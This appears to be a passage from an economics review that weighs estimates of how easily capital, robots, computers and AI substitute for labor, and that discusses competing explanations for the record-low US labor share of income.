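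Ohanian and colleagues test the model on data from after 1992. With the original elasticities, it predicts the skill premium well until the mid-2010s. But it also predicts that labor's share of income would rise from an average of 69 percent to about 78 percent by 2019, and the share actually fell. Adjusted for quality, the stock of equipment was more than 80 times as large in 2019 as in 1963, which in the model should have made graduates scarce and raised their income. Even when re-estimated, the model misses the three-point fall in labor's share since 2000. It is therefore more reliable for predicting how pay is divided between workers than how much income workers receive in total.

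More equipment can raise the wages of less educated workers even when σ₂ is above 1, because each of them has more of the bundle to work with. By the same rule that applies to AI and labor when other capital is fixed, their wage falls only if σ₂ exceeds 1 divided by the income share of buildings, or about 8. All three estimates are well below that.

### Graduates and other workers

In this model, σ₂ is also the elasticity between graduates and less educated workers, which economists have estimated many times in other ways. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021) collects 729 estimates from 76 studies. Their mean is 1.9 and their median is 1.4, close to the 1.5 that most applied work uses.

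Havranek and colleagues find that publication bias accounts for much of the mean, which drops to about 1 once they correct for it. A further bias comes from how researchers run the regression. Most regress the skill premium on the relative number of graduates to estimate 1/σ, then invert the result. Errors in the data on workers pull the coefficient toward zero, and inverting a number that is too small gives a σ that is too large. If the true σ is 1 and errors make up a third of the variation in the measured relative number of graduates, the coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.67 and the estimated σ is 1.5. Inverted estimates are on average 1.5 higher than direct ones.

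Havranek and colleagues estimate 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States when they give more weight to better-designed studies. Like the preferred value in Gechert and colleagues' meta-analysis, this range depends on the researchers' judgment of which studies are well designed. The range matters for capital-skill complementarity because a σ₂ of 0.75 would be no higher than Ohanian and colleagues' value for σ₁, and equipment would no longer favor graduates.

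The studies may conflict partly because they hold different things fixed. When the number of graduates rises and the stock of equipment doesn't, each graduate has less equipment, which lowers the skill premium further. A study that ignored equipment would then find an elasticity of about 1.1 even if Krusell and colleagues' values were right, which explains some of the gap between the estimates but not all of it.

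This elasticity matters most for AI's effects if AI does graduates' work. If AI in effect added 10 percent to the supply of graduates, the skill premium would fall by about 6 percent at an elasticity of 1.5 and by about 12 percent at 0.75.

### Workers and their tools

Education is a coarse way to sort workers, since a nurse and an accountant may both have degrees but use different machines. *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, 2023) estimated how easily tools replace workers in each occupational group.

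National accounts record how much equipment the country has but not who uses it, so Caunedo and colleagues worked from lists of the tools used in each occupation. A dental assistant's list, for example, includes air compressors, cutting instruments and personal computers. The lists for recent years come from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and software extracted those for the 1970s from a 1977 dictionary of job titles. For each of 24 types of equipment and software, they then divided the national stock among 327 occupations, according to how many workers and how many tools of that type each occupation had.

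Estimates based on changes in costs and spending between 1984 and 2015 give an average elasticity between capital and labor of 1.5 in low- and middle-skill occupations and 0.81 in high-skill ones. The estimate for the economy as a whole is 0.88. The higher elasticity in less-skilled occupations supports the pattern in Krusell and colleagues' model, and the estimates do not rely on that model's nested production function.

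Whether cheaper tools reduce employment in an occupation also depends on demand for its work. Caunedo and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 1.34 between the outputs of different occupations. Cheaper tools therefore increase employment in an occupation if its own capital-labor elasticity is below roughly 1.34 and reduce it if the elasticity is higher. By their estimates, managers, technicians and mechanics gained from cheaper tools, while machine operators, sales staff and office administrators lost.

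These differences in elasticity help explain why low-skill services gained share of employment while precision production lost it, even though tools became cheaper at similar rates in both. In Caunedo and colleagues' model, cheaper equipment accounts for almost all of the movement of US workers between occupations over the three decades. If every occupation had the same elasticity, it would account for only 17 percent, so a forecast that used one average elasticity would have missed most of the movement.

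However, the data don't include how long workers used each tool, so an occupation that uses more kinds of tools is counted as having more capital. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. The elasticities of 1.5 and 0.81 average to the economy-wide 0.88 only if high-skill occupations have about nine tenths of the weight, and shifts between occupations should raise the economy-wide figure above that average. Either the economy-wide figure is too low or some of the occupational ones are too high.

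A bigger problem for estimating mass displacement is how the data treat fully automated jobs. Digital projectors have replaced most film projectionists, and cinema managers and front-of-house staff now operate them. The data therefore count the projector as a tool of those staff. An elasticity for projectionists would measure substitution only among those who still had the job, so estimates of this kind can miss cases where machines replace workers entirely.

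### Industrial robots

Firms buy industrial robots to do work that people did before, so the elasticity should be high. Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, estimated it with robot prices from Japan, which supplies about a third of the world's robots. The Japanese data list separate prices for robots that do different jobs, such as welding, and Adachi matched these jobs to US occupations. To keep American demand from affecting the prices, Adachi used only sales to countries other than the US.

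Robots tend to become more capable as they become cheaper, so either change could explain a fall in an occupation's wages. Adachi uses a model of the labor market to infer how much robots' capability improved in each occupation, and assumes that the remaining unexplained wage changes are unrelated to Japanese robot prices.

| Occupations | Robot-labor elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All, with a single elasticity | 2.05 | 0.19 |
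| Production | 2.71 | 0.32 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| Other routine work | 1.96 | 0.17 |
| Manual services | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Abstract work | 1.01 | 0.62 |

The first four estimates are clearly above 1. The last two are too imprecise to distinguish strong complements from an elasticity of 2, so they provide little evidence about office work.

In Adachi's model, robots and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, and the elasticity for an occupation is higher when their relative productivity varies less from task to task. A small fall in the price of robots shifts many tasks from workers to robots if robots are about as good as people at most of the occupation's tasks, but hardly any if they are excellent at some and useless at others.

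The elasticity can be above 2 for robots and well below 1 for capital as a whole, because robots are a tiny part of capital. Caunedo and colleagues cite survey data showing that robots made up 0.7 percent of US equipment spending in 2019. Even so, Adachi estimates that robots raised pay at the 90th percentile by 6.4 percent relative to the median between 1990 and 2007.

In production and transportation, where the share of tasks done by robots roughly tripled, Adachi attributes more of the increase to better robots than to cheaper ones. An elasticity measures the response to price, so it was not the main reason for the increase. Someone who had known in 1990 both the true elasticity and the future path of robot prices would still have underestimated how far robots spread.

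### How easily one task makes up for another

Direct evidence on the cross-task elasticity is scarce. The closest estimates measure substitution between the outputs of different occupations.

| Source | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Caunedo and colleagues | 1.34 | Estimated from tools and costs in US occupations |
| Adachi | 0.73 to 0.83 | Estimated from robot prices and US wages |
| Humlum | 0.49 | Estimated from data on firms that adopt robots |
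| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 0.5 | Chosen for a task model |
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | Chosen for a task model |

Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure, from their 2022 model of automation and wages, follows Humlum's estimate, so the two are not independent. In a January 2026 presentation of *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and cited Acemoglu and Restrepo for it. By March, they had switched to 0.3, arguing that estimates of the capital-labor elasticity are an upper bound. This is a reasonable argument for a value below 0.5, but no study in the table estimates one as low as 0.3.

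The disagreement about whether the elasticity between occupations' outputs is above or below 1 is more serious. At 1.34, no occupation would be a weak link, because enough output from the automated ones could make up for a shortage from any other. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) instead explain the decline of middle-wage jobs with outputs that are gross complements (an elasticity below 1) and a capital-labor elasticity that is the same in every occupation. In their account, when machines make routine work cheaper, buyers want only a little more of it, so routine occupations need fewer people. Caunedo and colleagues let the capital-labor elasticity differ between occupations and can explain the same decline with outputs that are gross substitutes, so the decline alone doesn't show which account is right.

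Nobody observes the quantity or price of what an occupation produces, so each of these studies infers them from a model. Substitution between occupations also differs from substitution between tasks. If consumers buy fewer cars and more restaurant meals, the economy uses fewer welders and more cooks, although welding is still just as necessary for making a car. Estimates for the whole economy include such shifts, so they are probably higher than the elasticity between tasks within one product. The estimate of 1.34 is therefore weaker evidence against bottlenecks than it looks, and values near 0.8 are consistent with a lower elasticity between tasks.

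### The income share of computers

Computers have fallen in price far more than most inputs, which makes them a natural test case for cheap AI. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the computer share of US private business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent. With a CES function and fixed technology,

computer income / all other income is proportional to (price of computing / price of other inputs)^(1−σ)

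where σ is the elasticity between computers and all other inputs. Since computing kept getting cheaper after 2000, Jones and Tonetti read the decline in its share as a sign that σ is below 1.

But the size of the decline suggests a σ not far below 1. If computing became ten times cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000, the share's fall from 4.3 to 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.84. If it became only three times cheaper, the implied σ is about 0.66. With a σ of 0.3, a tenfold price fall would have cut the share to 0.9 percent.

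The late 1990s don't fit this reading. According to Luduvice and Pinheiro, the quality-adjusted price of information and communications technology fell by 77 percent between 1990 and 2001. With fixed technology, a rising share while the price was falling would require a σ above 1. σ is unlikely to have been above 1 in one decade and below it in the next, so something else must have changed.

The share of income going to computers may have fallen since 2000 because they took over fewer new tasks. In the task model, this share rises when computers take over new tasks and falls when they only improve at tasks they already do. Email, the web and office software gave computers many new uses in the 1990s, and later improvements may have gone mostly into existing ones. Someone who expects more from AI can therefore object that the fall reflects the limits of the computers of that time.

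This objection relies on part of Jones and Tonetti's argument, because running out of new uses lowers the share only if tasks are gross complements. If they were gross substitutes, cheaper computing in existing tasks would have kept raising the share. So the decline is reasonable evidence that the cross-task elasticity is below 1, and it is compatible with 0.3 if new uses offset most of the effect of falling prices. But the share could rise again if AI opened up new tasks quickly, and that rise could be larger and last longer than the one in the 1990s.

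The figures may also miss some of the income that computers generate. Firms don't report what their computers earn, so statisticians estimate it from the stock of machines and their user cost. If a company earns unusually high profits from its computers, those profits can show up as income from other assets. The trend also depends on how computers are defined. Ohanian and colleagues cite Eden and Gaggl (2018), who used a broad definition of information and communications technology that includes software. They found that its income share rose, and attributed half of the fall in labor's share to that rise. Cloud computing adds to the uncertainty, although when a firm rents computing from another US company, the income stays within private business. Until broad and narrow measures show the same trend, the decline in computers' income share is weaker evidence for a low σ than the growth in computing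 power makes it appear.

A machine with a small or falling income share can still displace many people. Caunedo and colleagues find that the share of US employment in the occupations that relied most on computers fell by 3.6 percentage points between 1984 and 2015, while wages in those occupations rose by about 1 percent a year.

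## The fall in labor's share of income and its rival explanations

US workers now receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since the official series began in 1947. Economists have proposed at least nine explanations for the decline, and most of them work just as well with a capital-labor elasticity (σ) below 1 as with one above 1. The decline therefore doesn't prove that σ is above 1, which would mean that machines replace people easily.

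### The US figures

In the nonfarm business sector, which produces about 76 percent of GDP, workers received 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and was still 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). Most of the 11-point fall since then came in the 2000s, with a steep drop during the financial crisis. From 2010 on, the share was mostly between 54 and 57 percent.

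The Bureau published third-quarter figures on November 5. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's database, shows that labor's share for all businesses, including farms, fell further, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent. If the nonfarm share fell at the same rate, it dropped by about 0.4 points, to roughly 52.4 percent.

The Commerce Department has a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. It fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and to 49.6 percent a year later (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). The year 2026 may become the only one since 1929 in which employees received less than half of US income.

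### Why measures differ

The two measures treat self-employed people differently. A plumber who owns a business earns a single income that is partly pay for work and partly a return on tools and a van. The Commerce figure counts none of it as employee pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes owners earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If the plumber works 2,000 hours and makes $70,000, and employees get $40 an hour, the Bureau counts $80,000 as labor income, which is more than the plumber made.

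Depreciation also affects both measures, because they divide by income before depreciation is subtracted. Suppose labor's part of every $100 of gross income falls from $60 to $57 while depreciation rises from $12 to $16, perhaps because firms buy more software and fewer buildings. The gross labor share falls by 3 points, but labor's share of income net of depreciation stays at about 68 percent.

Housing lowers the labor share in measures of the whole economy, because national accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would otherwise pay, and almost none of that goes to workers. In *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026) includes this among several objections to the recent alarm about the labor share. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent, rental income by 92 percent and taxes on production and imports by 87 percent. After-tax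 profits grew by 113 percent, but dividends and interest by only 52 percent, because companies kept most of the extra profit.

These points explain part of the decline in the Commerce measure. They explain less of the Bureau's record low, because the Bureau excludes owner-occupied housing from business output. Also, profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders.

### Other countries

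Grossman and Oberfield note that labor's share has fallen by a similar amount in many other countries. But Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, calculate that the average labor share in eleven other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Britain, rose by 0.06 percent a year between 1995 and 2021. Much of the disagreement comes from the starting date. A study that starts in 1995 misses an earlier fall in several European countries, where labor shares were unusually high around 1980.

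Technology alone does not easily explain the difference in timing, because European and Japanese firms could buy the same computers and robots as American firms after 2000, when the US share fell most.

### Cheaper capital and information technology

Karabarbounis and Neiman blamed cheaper investment goods for the fall in labor's share. Between the late 1970s and the early 2010s, investment goods became about 25 percent cheaper relative to other goods worldwide, while labor's share fell by about 5 percentage points. At their σ of 1.25, a 25 percent fall in the cost of capital raises capital's share from 35 to about 37.6 percent, an increase equal to roughly half of labor's loss.

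Eden and Gaggl (2019), in *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share*, raise two problems with this account. Most estimates of σ are at or below 1, and the price of the capital stock as a whole has stayed about constant since the 1970s, in the United States and worldwide. Prices fell steeply only for information and communications technology. Computers wear out quickly and firms replace them often, so they make up a larger share of new investment than of the existing capital stock. The price of investment goods therefore falls in a country that buys many computers, even if computers cost the same everywhere.

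Eden and Gaggl find that labor's share of income fell most in the countries where investment prices fell most because information technology made up more of investment there. The pattern across countries is therefore evidence about substitution between information technology and labor, not between all capital and labor. In their model, cheaper information technology accounts for roughly 40 percent of the decline in labor's share in the US and more than a quarter of the global decline, whatever the value of σ for capital as a whole.

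Labor's share can fall even with an overall σ below 1 if the only capital that becomes cheaper is the kind that replaces workers most easily. The overall σ describes what happens when all kinds of capital become cheaper together.

The main weakness is that Eden and Gaggl treat all income that does not go to workers as a return on capital. If weaker competition raised companies' profits, the model would count some of those profits as income from machines. The size of the effect also depends on how easily information technology replaces labor, and Jones and Tonetti's narrower data on computers suggest that computers and labor are gross complements.

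### Automation of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the decline to automation, which can lower labor's share even if σ is low. In the simplest task model, labor's share equals the fraction of tasks people perform, so machines would have had to take over about 11 percent of all tasks in 26 years to account for the whole fall since 2000.

The best evidence comes from differences between industries. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) shows that labor's share fell further in industries that adopted more robots, specialized machinery and software. Its main measure of how many tasks an industry automated, though, is based on the fall in that industry's labor share. This is reasonable for explaining wage inequality, the paper's purpose, but it can't provide independent evidence that automation caused the fall.

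### Market power and large firms

Machines may have little to do with the decline if companies have raised their prices relative to their costs. With a markup (price divided by cost),

labor's share of income = labor's share of costs / markup

If prices equaled costs in 2000, a 21 percent markup by 2026 would explain the entire fall in labor's share from 63.9 to 52.8 percent, even if workers and machines could not replace each other at all.

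*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, 2020) estimated that the average US markup rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. With labor's share of costs unchanged, that rise would have cut labor's share of income by a quarter, which is more than it actually fell. The estimate covers listed companies and depends on which costs researchers treat as rising with output. If firms now spend more on software, marketing and management, and researchers count these as fixed costs, the measured markup rises even if profits don't.

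Simcha Barkai reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020). Barkai multiplied the capital stock by its user cost and found that capital costs and labor income had both fallen as shares of output, leaving a larger share for profit. This result depends on low interest rates having made capital cheap. If investors still demanded high returns because of risk, or if firms owned valuable capital that the statistics miss, part of the apparent profit is a return on capital.

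A related explanation is the growth of "superstar" firms, which need few workers for each dollar of sales. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size with labor shares of 70 and 40 percent, so the average is 55 percent. If the second firm grows to 70 percent of the industry, the average falls to 49 percent, even though neither firm's labor share has changed. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) found that most of the US decline came from business moving toward firms with low labor shares, while the typical firm's labor share changed much less.

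More recent data are consistent with this. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, divides the economy into 14 sectors and finds that the entire decline between 2019 and 2024 happened within sectors. But that could mean either that large firms gained business from smaller competitors or that firms of every size automated. The superstar explanation also does not explain why some firms grew so much. They may have faced less competition, or they may have automated more successfully. If they automated more successfully, the superstar explanation overlaps with Acemoglu and Restrepo's.

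### Trade, unions and slower growth

Offshoring is one explanation for the fall in labor's share. When a US manufacturer moves assembly abroad and keeps design and automated production at home, its domestic labor share falls. Before the early 2010s, much of the decline in labor's share was in manufacturing and in wholesale and retail trade, which fits this explanation. But manufacturing now produces only about a tenth of US GDP, so even a 20-point fall in its labor share would lower the national share by about 2 points. Labor's share also fell in China, which gained many of the jobs that richer countries lost.

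Weaker unions could reduce labor's share in two ways. If a union bargains only over pay and the firm then decides how many people to hire, lower pay leads the firm to use more workers per machine. Labor's share then falls only if σ is below 1, and the effect is small. At σ = 0.5, a 10 percent wage cut lowers a labor share of 63.9 percent by about 1 point. If the union also wins workers part of the firm's profits, weakening it lowers labor's share at any σ, and by more. The evidence for either effect is inconclusive. US union membership fell for decades before 2000, while labor's share stayed near 63 percent.

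Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2017) argue in *The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share* that slower growth can lower labor's share. In their model, people respond to slower growth by getting more education relative to the technology they work with. Because educated workers and machines are complements, this raises capital's share of income. A slowdown of one percentage point in the growth of income per person can explain between half and all of the US decline in labor's share.

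Data on interest rates give this explanation some support. Liberty Street Economics' *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026) relates labor's share to the natural rate of interest, the real interest rate consistent with stable inflation and normal output. Between 1970 and 2025, a natural rate one percentage point lower was associated with a labor share about 2.5 points lower. The natural rate has fallen from between 2.5 and 4 percent before 2000 to about 1 percent recently, which corresponds to a fall of 4 to 7 points in labor's share. The relationship hardly changes when the model includes a separate time trend, so it isn't simply a result of both series declining over time.

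This relationship is consistent with a σ above 1, since lower interest rates make capital cheaper. It could also arise with a σ below 1 if slower growth lowered both interest rates and labor's share. The fall in labor's share could itself lower interest rates if automation shifts income to wealthy people who save more.

### The accounting of intellectual property

Some of the decline may come from a change in what statisticians count as investment. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for its own use. US statisticians once treated that software as an ordinary expense, which gave a labor share of 60 percent. They now count it as an investment the company has produced, so measured output rises to $110, wages stay at $60, and labor's share falls to 54.5 percent. They made this change for software in 1999 and for research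 and development in 2013, and revised earlier years to match.

Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that the entire long-run decline in labor's share in the US national accounts is explained by the change to counting spending on intellectual property products as investment. Under this treatment, labor's share falls over time because firms invest more in these products than they used to.

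This explanation can't account for the whole fall since 2000 on the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure. If these investments made up 5 percent of output in 2000, they would have had to exceed 20 percent by 2026 to explain it all, far above their actual level. Their growth is also a real change in how firms produce, and somebody receives the income they generate. The new accounts assign all of that income to the owners of capital, although some may reach employees through shares and stock options.

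### Why the explanations add up to more than the decline

*The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* reviewed this literature and concluded that the papers together "explain the phenomenon many times over", a problem the sizes above illustrate.

| Explanation | Part of the decline it would explain |
|---|---|
| Cheaper investment goods | About half (world) |
| Cheaper information technology | About 40% (US), over 25% (world) |
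| Slower productivity growth | Half to all (US) |
| Accounting of intellectual property | All (US) |
| Higher markups | More than all (US) |

The US figures add up to about twice the decline, even excluding markups, partly because the causes overlap. Cheap computers may have helped large firms grow, large firms may have used their size to raise markups, and competition from imports may have pushed manufacturers to automate. Each study then attributes the whole chain of events to the cause it examines.

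Another reason is that many of the studies compare industries, firms or regions. Suppose labor's share falls 4 points further in industries that automate than in the rest, and half the economy automates. Multiplying the two suggests that automation lowered the national share by 2 points, but this assumes that the other industries were unaffected. If automation makes factory goods cheaper and customers spend the savings on restaurants and health care, where labor's share is higher, the national share falls by less. A comparison between industries can't detect economy-wide effects like this.

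The studies also cover different periods and use different measures, so the percentages in the table aren't all parts of the same number.

### What the decline reveals about σ

Capital accumulation could have caused part of the fall if σ is above 1. At the growth rates in Young's data, capital per unit of labor rises by 56 percent in 26 years. The next table shows how accumulation would have changed the labor share from its 2000 level of 63.9 percent, according to the CES formula, if technology and markups had stayed the same.

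| Capital-labor elasticity | Labor share in 2026 from accumulation alone | Fall left for other causes to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 21 points |
| 1 | 64% | 11 points |
| 1.25 | 62% | 9 points |
| 2 | 59% | 6 points |

Every row is consistent with the actual share of 52.8 percent, so we can't infer σ from the decline. Even at σ = 2, capital accumulation explains less than half of the decline. At Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25, it explains about 2 of the 11 percentage points.

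At σ = 0.5, which is close to many of the factory and industry estimates, other causes must have lowered labor's share by about 21 points. If automation caused this drop, machines took over tasks very quickly, but if markups caused it, the drop has little to do with how easily machines replace people. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for AI, even though σ is the same in both.

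### Can a falling labor share raise wages?

In growth theory, wages can rise while labor's share falls, and Autor and Kausik estimate how often this happens. They assume that each level of automation has its own production function, and ask which labor share gives the highest wage for a given amount of capital per hour of work. They find that labor's share is above this wage-maximizing share in all twelve countries they study, so more automation would raise the average wage.

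For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in labor's share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) raises the wage by 2.4 percent. The share fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, so the decline added about 0.24 percent a year to wages, or 16 percent of real wage growth. In the other eleven countries, where the share rose, they estimate the rise reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

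Autor and Kausik acknowledge that their result requires competitive markets. If firms used market power to lower labor's share, wages would fall too. The 16 percent figure therefore holds only if technology or capital accumulation caused the whole US decline, and the evidence on markups and accounting casts doubt on that.

A less visible assumption matters even more. They hold total productivity fixed while labor's share changes, and what that means depends on the units used for capital and labor. With σ close to 1, as in their US estimate of 0.92, their formula is approximately

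percentage rise in the wage when labor's share falls by 1 percent = labor share × ln(capital per hour) − 1

With a labor share of 60 percent and $300 of capital per hour of work, this gives a rise of 2.4 percent. If capital is counted in thousands of dollars, capital per hour becomes 0.3, its logarithm is negative, and the formula gives a fall of 1.7 percent, even though the economy is the same. The data can't show which units are right, because Autor and Kausik subtract this effect from output before they run their regression instead of estimating it.

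Choosing dollars amounts to an optimistic assumption about what machines cost. In the simplest task model, with an elasticity of 1 across tasks and a fixed amount of capital, their estimate implies that machines do newly automated work for about one three-hundredth of what workers cost. Wages rise in that model only if machines cost less than about a fifth as much as the workers they replace. This condition becomes much easier to meet over time. If higher returns attract investment until the return on capital falls back to its old level, any cost saving raises the average wage.

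Automation may well have raised US wages, but the 16 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

### How much of the recent fall is due to AI

Labor's share had lost at least 7 of the 11 points it has fallen since 2000 before the current generation of AI systems existed. For the rest, Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, links rising productivity and labor's low share "at least in part" to AI adoption but doesn't say how large a part. Phillips mentions researchers who believe AI already holds down pay but gives no figure either. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom. He attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment, and thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated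 income in fewer firms.

The official figures for 2026 favor Daco's view. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It grew by 2.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, close to its average of 2.1 percent since 1947, and hours worked rose slightly.

Prices explain more of the latest drop. Labor's share falls whenever the price of output rises faster than the labor cost of producing it. In the second quarter, businesses' labor cost per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 1.2 percent, while their prices rose at 7.4 percent. Roytburg attributes the inflation in this period to oil. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose at an annual rate of 43 percent.

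AI may still contribute to the fall in labor's share through the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. But Liberty Street Economics found in June that the decline since the pandemic, then 1.6 points, resembled declines in earlier recoveries. In several recoveries before 2000, labor's share rose again later in the expansion, but it did not in the two long expansions that followed.

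## Estimates made with data on AI itself

National accounts have no entry for AI. Statisticians count it under software, computers and research, and record much of firms' spending on it as purchases of services. So economists who want to know how easily AI replaces other inputs first have to work out what AI costs and how much of it firms use. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 attempt this. Two of them build new price series for AI but then estimate their elasticities from data on computers and software in general, so they provide less evidence about AI than they seem to.

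### How fast AI has become cheaper

Luduvice and Pinheiro measure the price of the chips that train and run AI models. The price tag alone is misleading, because each generation of chips does more work than the last. They therefore use a hedonic regression, which explains a product's price by its characteristics:

log(release price) = year effect + β₁ log(operations per second) + β₂ log(memory) + β₃ log(power use)

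The year effect shows how much a chip with the same characteristics would have cost in each year. That price fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 percent a year, much faster than information technology prices fell in the 1990s. The sample is small, however, because only 56 chips released since 2013 have a known price, about five a year. Most chips that companies build for their own use have no known price.

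Most firms pay an AI company by the token instead of buying such chips. A token is a chunk of text about three quarters of a word long. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, collected the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token trended down by 24.5 percent a year. Newer models are also more capable, so the researchers divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one number. The adjusted price fell by 38.5 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 56 percent.

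The adjustment for capability is hard to defend as a precise measure because the zero point of the index is arbitrary. The index puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so dividing by the score makes a GPT-5 token count as 15 percent more output than a Claude 3.5 Sonnet token. If the scale started 100 points higher, the scores would be 30 and 50, and a GPT-5 token would count as 67 percent more output. Models that reason at length also use more tokens for each task, so the cost of a finished task may fall more slowly than the cost of a token.

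AI has become much cheaper on either measure, but estimating the elasticity σ also requires knowing how much the use of AI has changed relative to other inputs.

### AI, graduates and equipment

Luduvice and Pinheiro measure the economy's stock of AI by adding up investment in AI companies since 2013, adjusting it for the fall in chip prices and subtracting depreciation of 15.6 percent a year. In 2019 dollars, the stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. The measure is rough because the investment data include mergers and acquisitions, which transfer ownership of existing companies without creating any equipment.

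The series is also too short for their statistical method, so they estimate the elasticity from official US data on computers and peripherals, a category that includes AI chips and servers but also ordinary office machines. They use the new chip price index only as an instrument, to help isolate how computer investment responds to prices. The elasticity they report for AI is therefore an elasticity for computers, which they count as AI from 2013 on.

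Their production function adds one layer to Krusell and colleagues' model of capital-skill complementarity. Graduates and equipment first form a bundle X, which then combines with AI capital to form a larger bundle B:

B = [ μX^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−μ)AI^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

B then combines with less educated workers, and the result combines with buildings. In this formula, σ is the elasticity between AI and the bundle of graduates and equipment. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate it at 0.89, which makes AI and that bundle weak gross complements.

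This nesting rules out some results regardless of the data. Because AI combines with graduates and equipment as a single package, the estimates can't show AI replacing accountants while making trucks more useful. The model also assumes that less educated workers don't work with AI directly.

Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate the elasticities by finding the seven parameter values that bring the model closest to 22 conditions in US data from 1963 to 2024. Many of the conditions concern workers and ordinary capital, such as the pay of graduates relative to other workers, labor's share of income, and equal returns on equipment and buildings. The conditions specific to AI require that, from 2013 on, computers earn the same return as buildings and that this return covers their user cost. If investors earn the same return on every kind of capital, economists can infer from the price of a computer how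 much the last computer adds to output. Comparing that amount with the number of computers helps determine σ.

The estimate's conventional 95 percent confidence interval is narrow, from 0.88 to 0.91. Because the series is short, Luduvice and Pinheiro also re-estimate the model on 500 artificial histories, each made by drawing five-year blocks of the data at random and putting them in chronological order. This gives a range of 0.76 to 0.95. When they leave the blocks in random order, most of the runs end at the limits they set for the parameters, and the rest give values as low as 0.41.

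None of these runs puts σ above 1, but the search always started below 1 and did not directly explore values above it. In a separate check, values above 1 fit the data substantially worse. The finding that σ is below 1 is therefore better supported than the narrow confidence interval, as long as the nesting is right.

The result may not have much to do with AI. The estimate hardly changes when Luduvice and Pinheiro drop any one of the AI conditions, but it moves to the edge of the range they allow when they drop the condition on labor's share, on relative pay or on the level of output. They also repeat the analysis counting computers as AI from 1995, 2000 or 2005, and get values between 0.89 and 0.92. They present this as a sign of robustness, and it is one for an estimate about computers, but an elasticity that is about the same with a 1995 start can't reflect anything special about the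 AI systems of the 2020s.

AI's small size in the data also limits the estimate. In the estimated model, AI receives 2.4 percent of the income of bundle B. If the amount of AI grew tenfold while graduates and equipment stayed the same, its share would fall to 1.8 percent at σ = 0.89 and rise to 3.5 percent at σ = 1.2. These outcomes differ by less than two percentage points, a gap that is easy to confuse with the effect of a change in technology or measurement. The AI conditions also cover little more than a decade.

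In this function, more AI raises graduates' pay relative to that of other workers whether σ is 0.89 or 1.2, because both values are below 2.7, the elasticity between B and less educated workers.

### AI's share of income

Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking AI's spread by its share of income and the rate at which its price falls. If production follows a CES function and technology is fixed, these together show whether σ between AI and labor is above or below 1. Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the falling income share of computers.

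They can't yet apply this to AI, so they estimate elasticities for older digital capital instead. Their data cover nine industries in 12 countries, including the United States, Germany and Britain. They average the data over 1998 to 2007 and 2011 to 2019 and relate changes in prices to changes in each input's share of costs.

| Inputs compared | Cross-price elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|
| All capital and labor | 0.54 |
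| Information and communications technology and all other inputs | 0.82 |
| Software and all other inputs | 0.39 |

All three values are below 1, and the value for all capital is close to many of the factory and industry estimates. The gap between 0.82 and 0.39 is a reason for caution, though, because software is part of information and communications technology. A forecaster who treats AI as software would use a much lower number than one who treats it as software and computers together.

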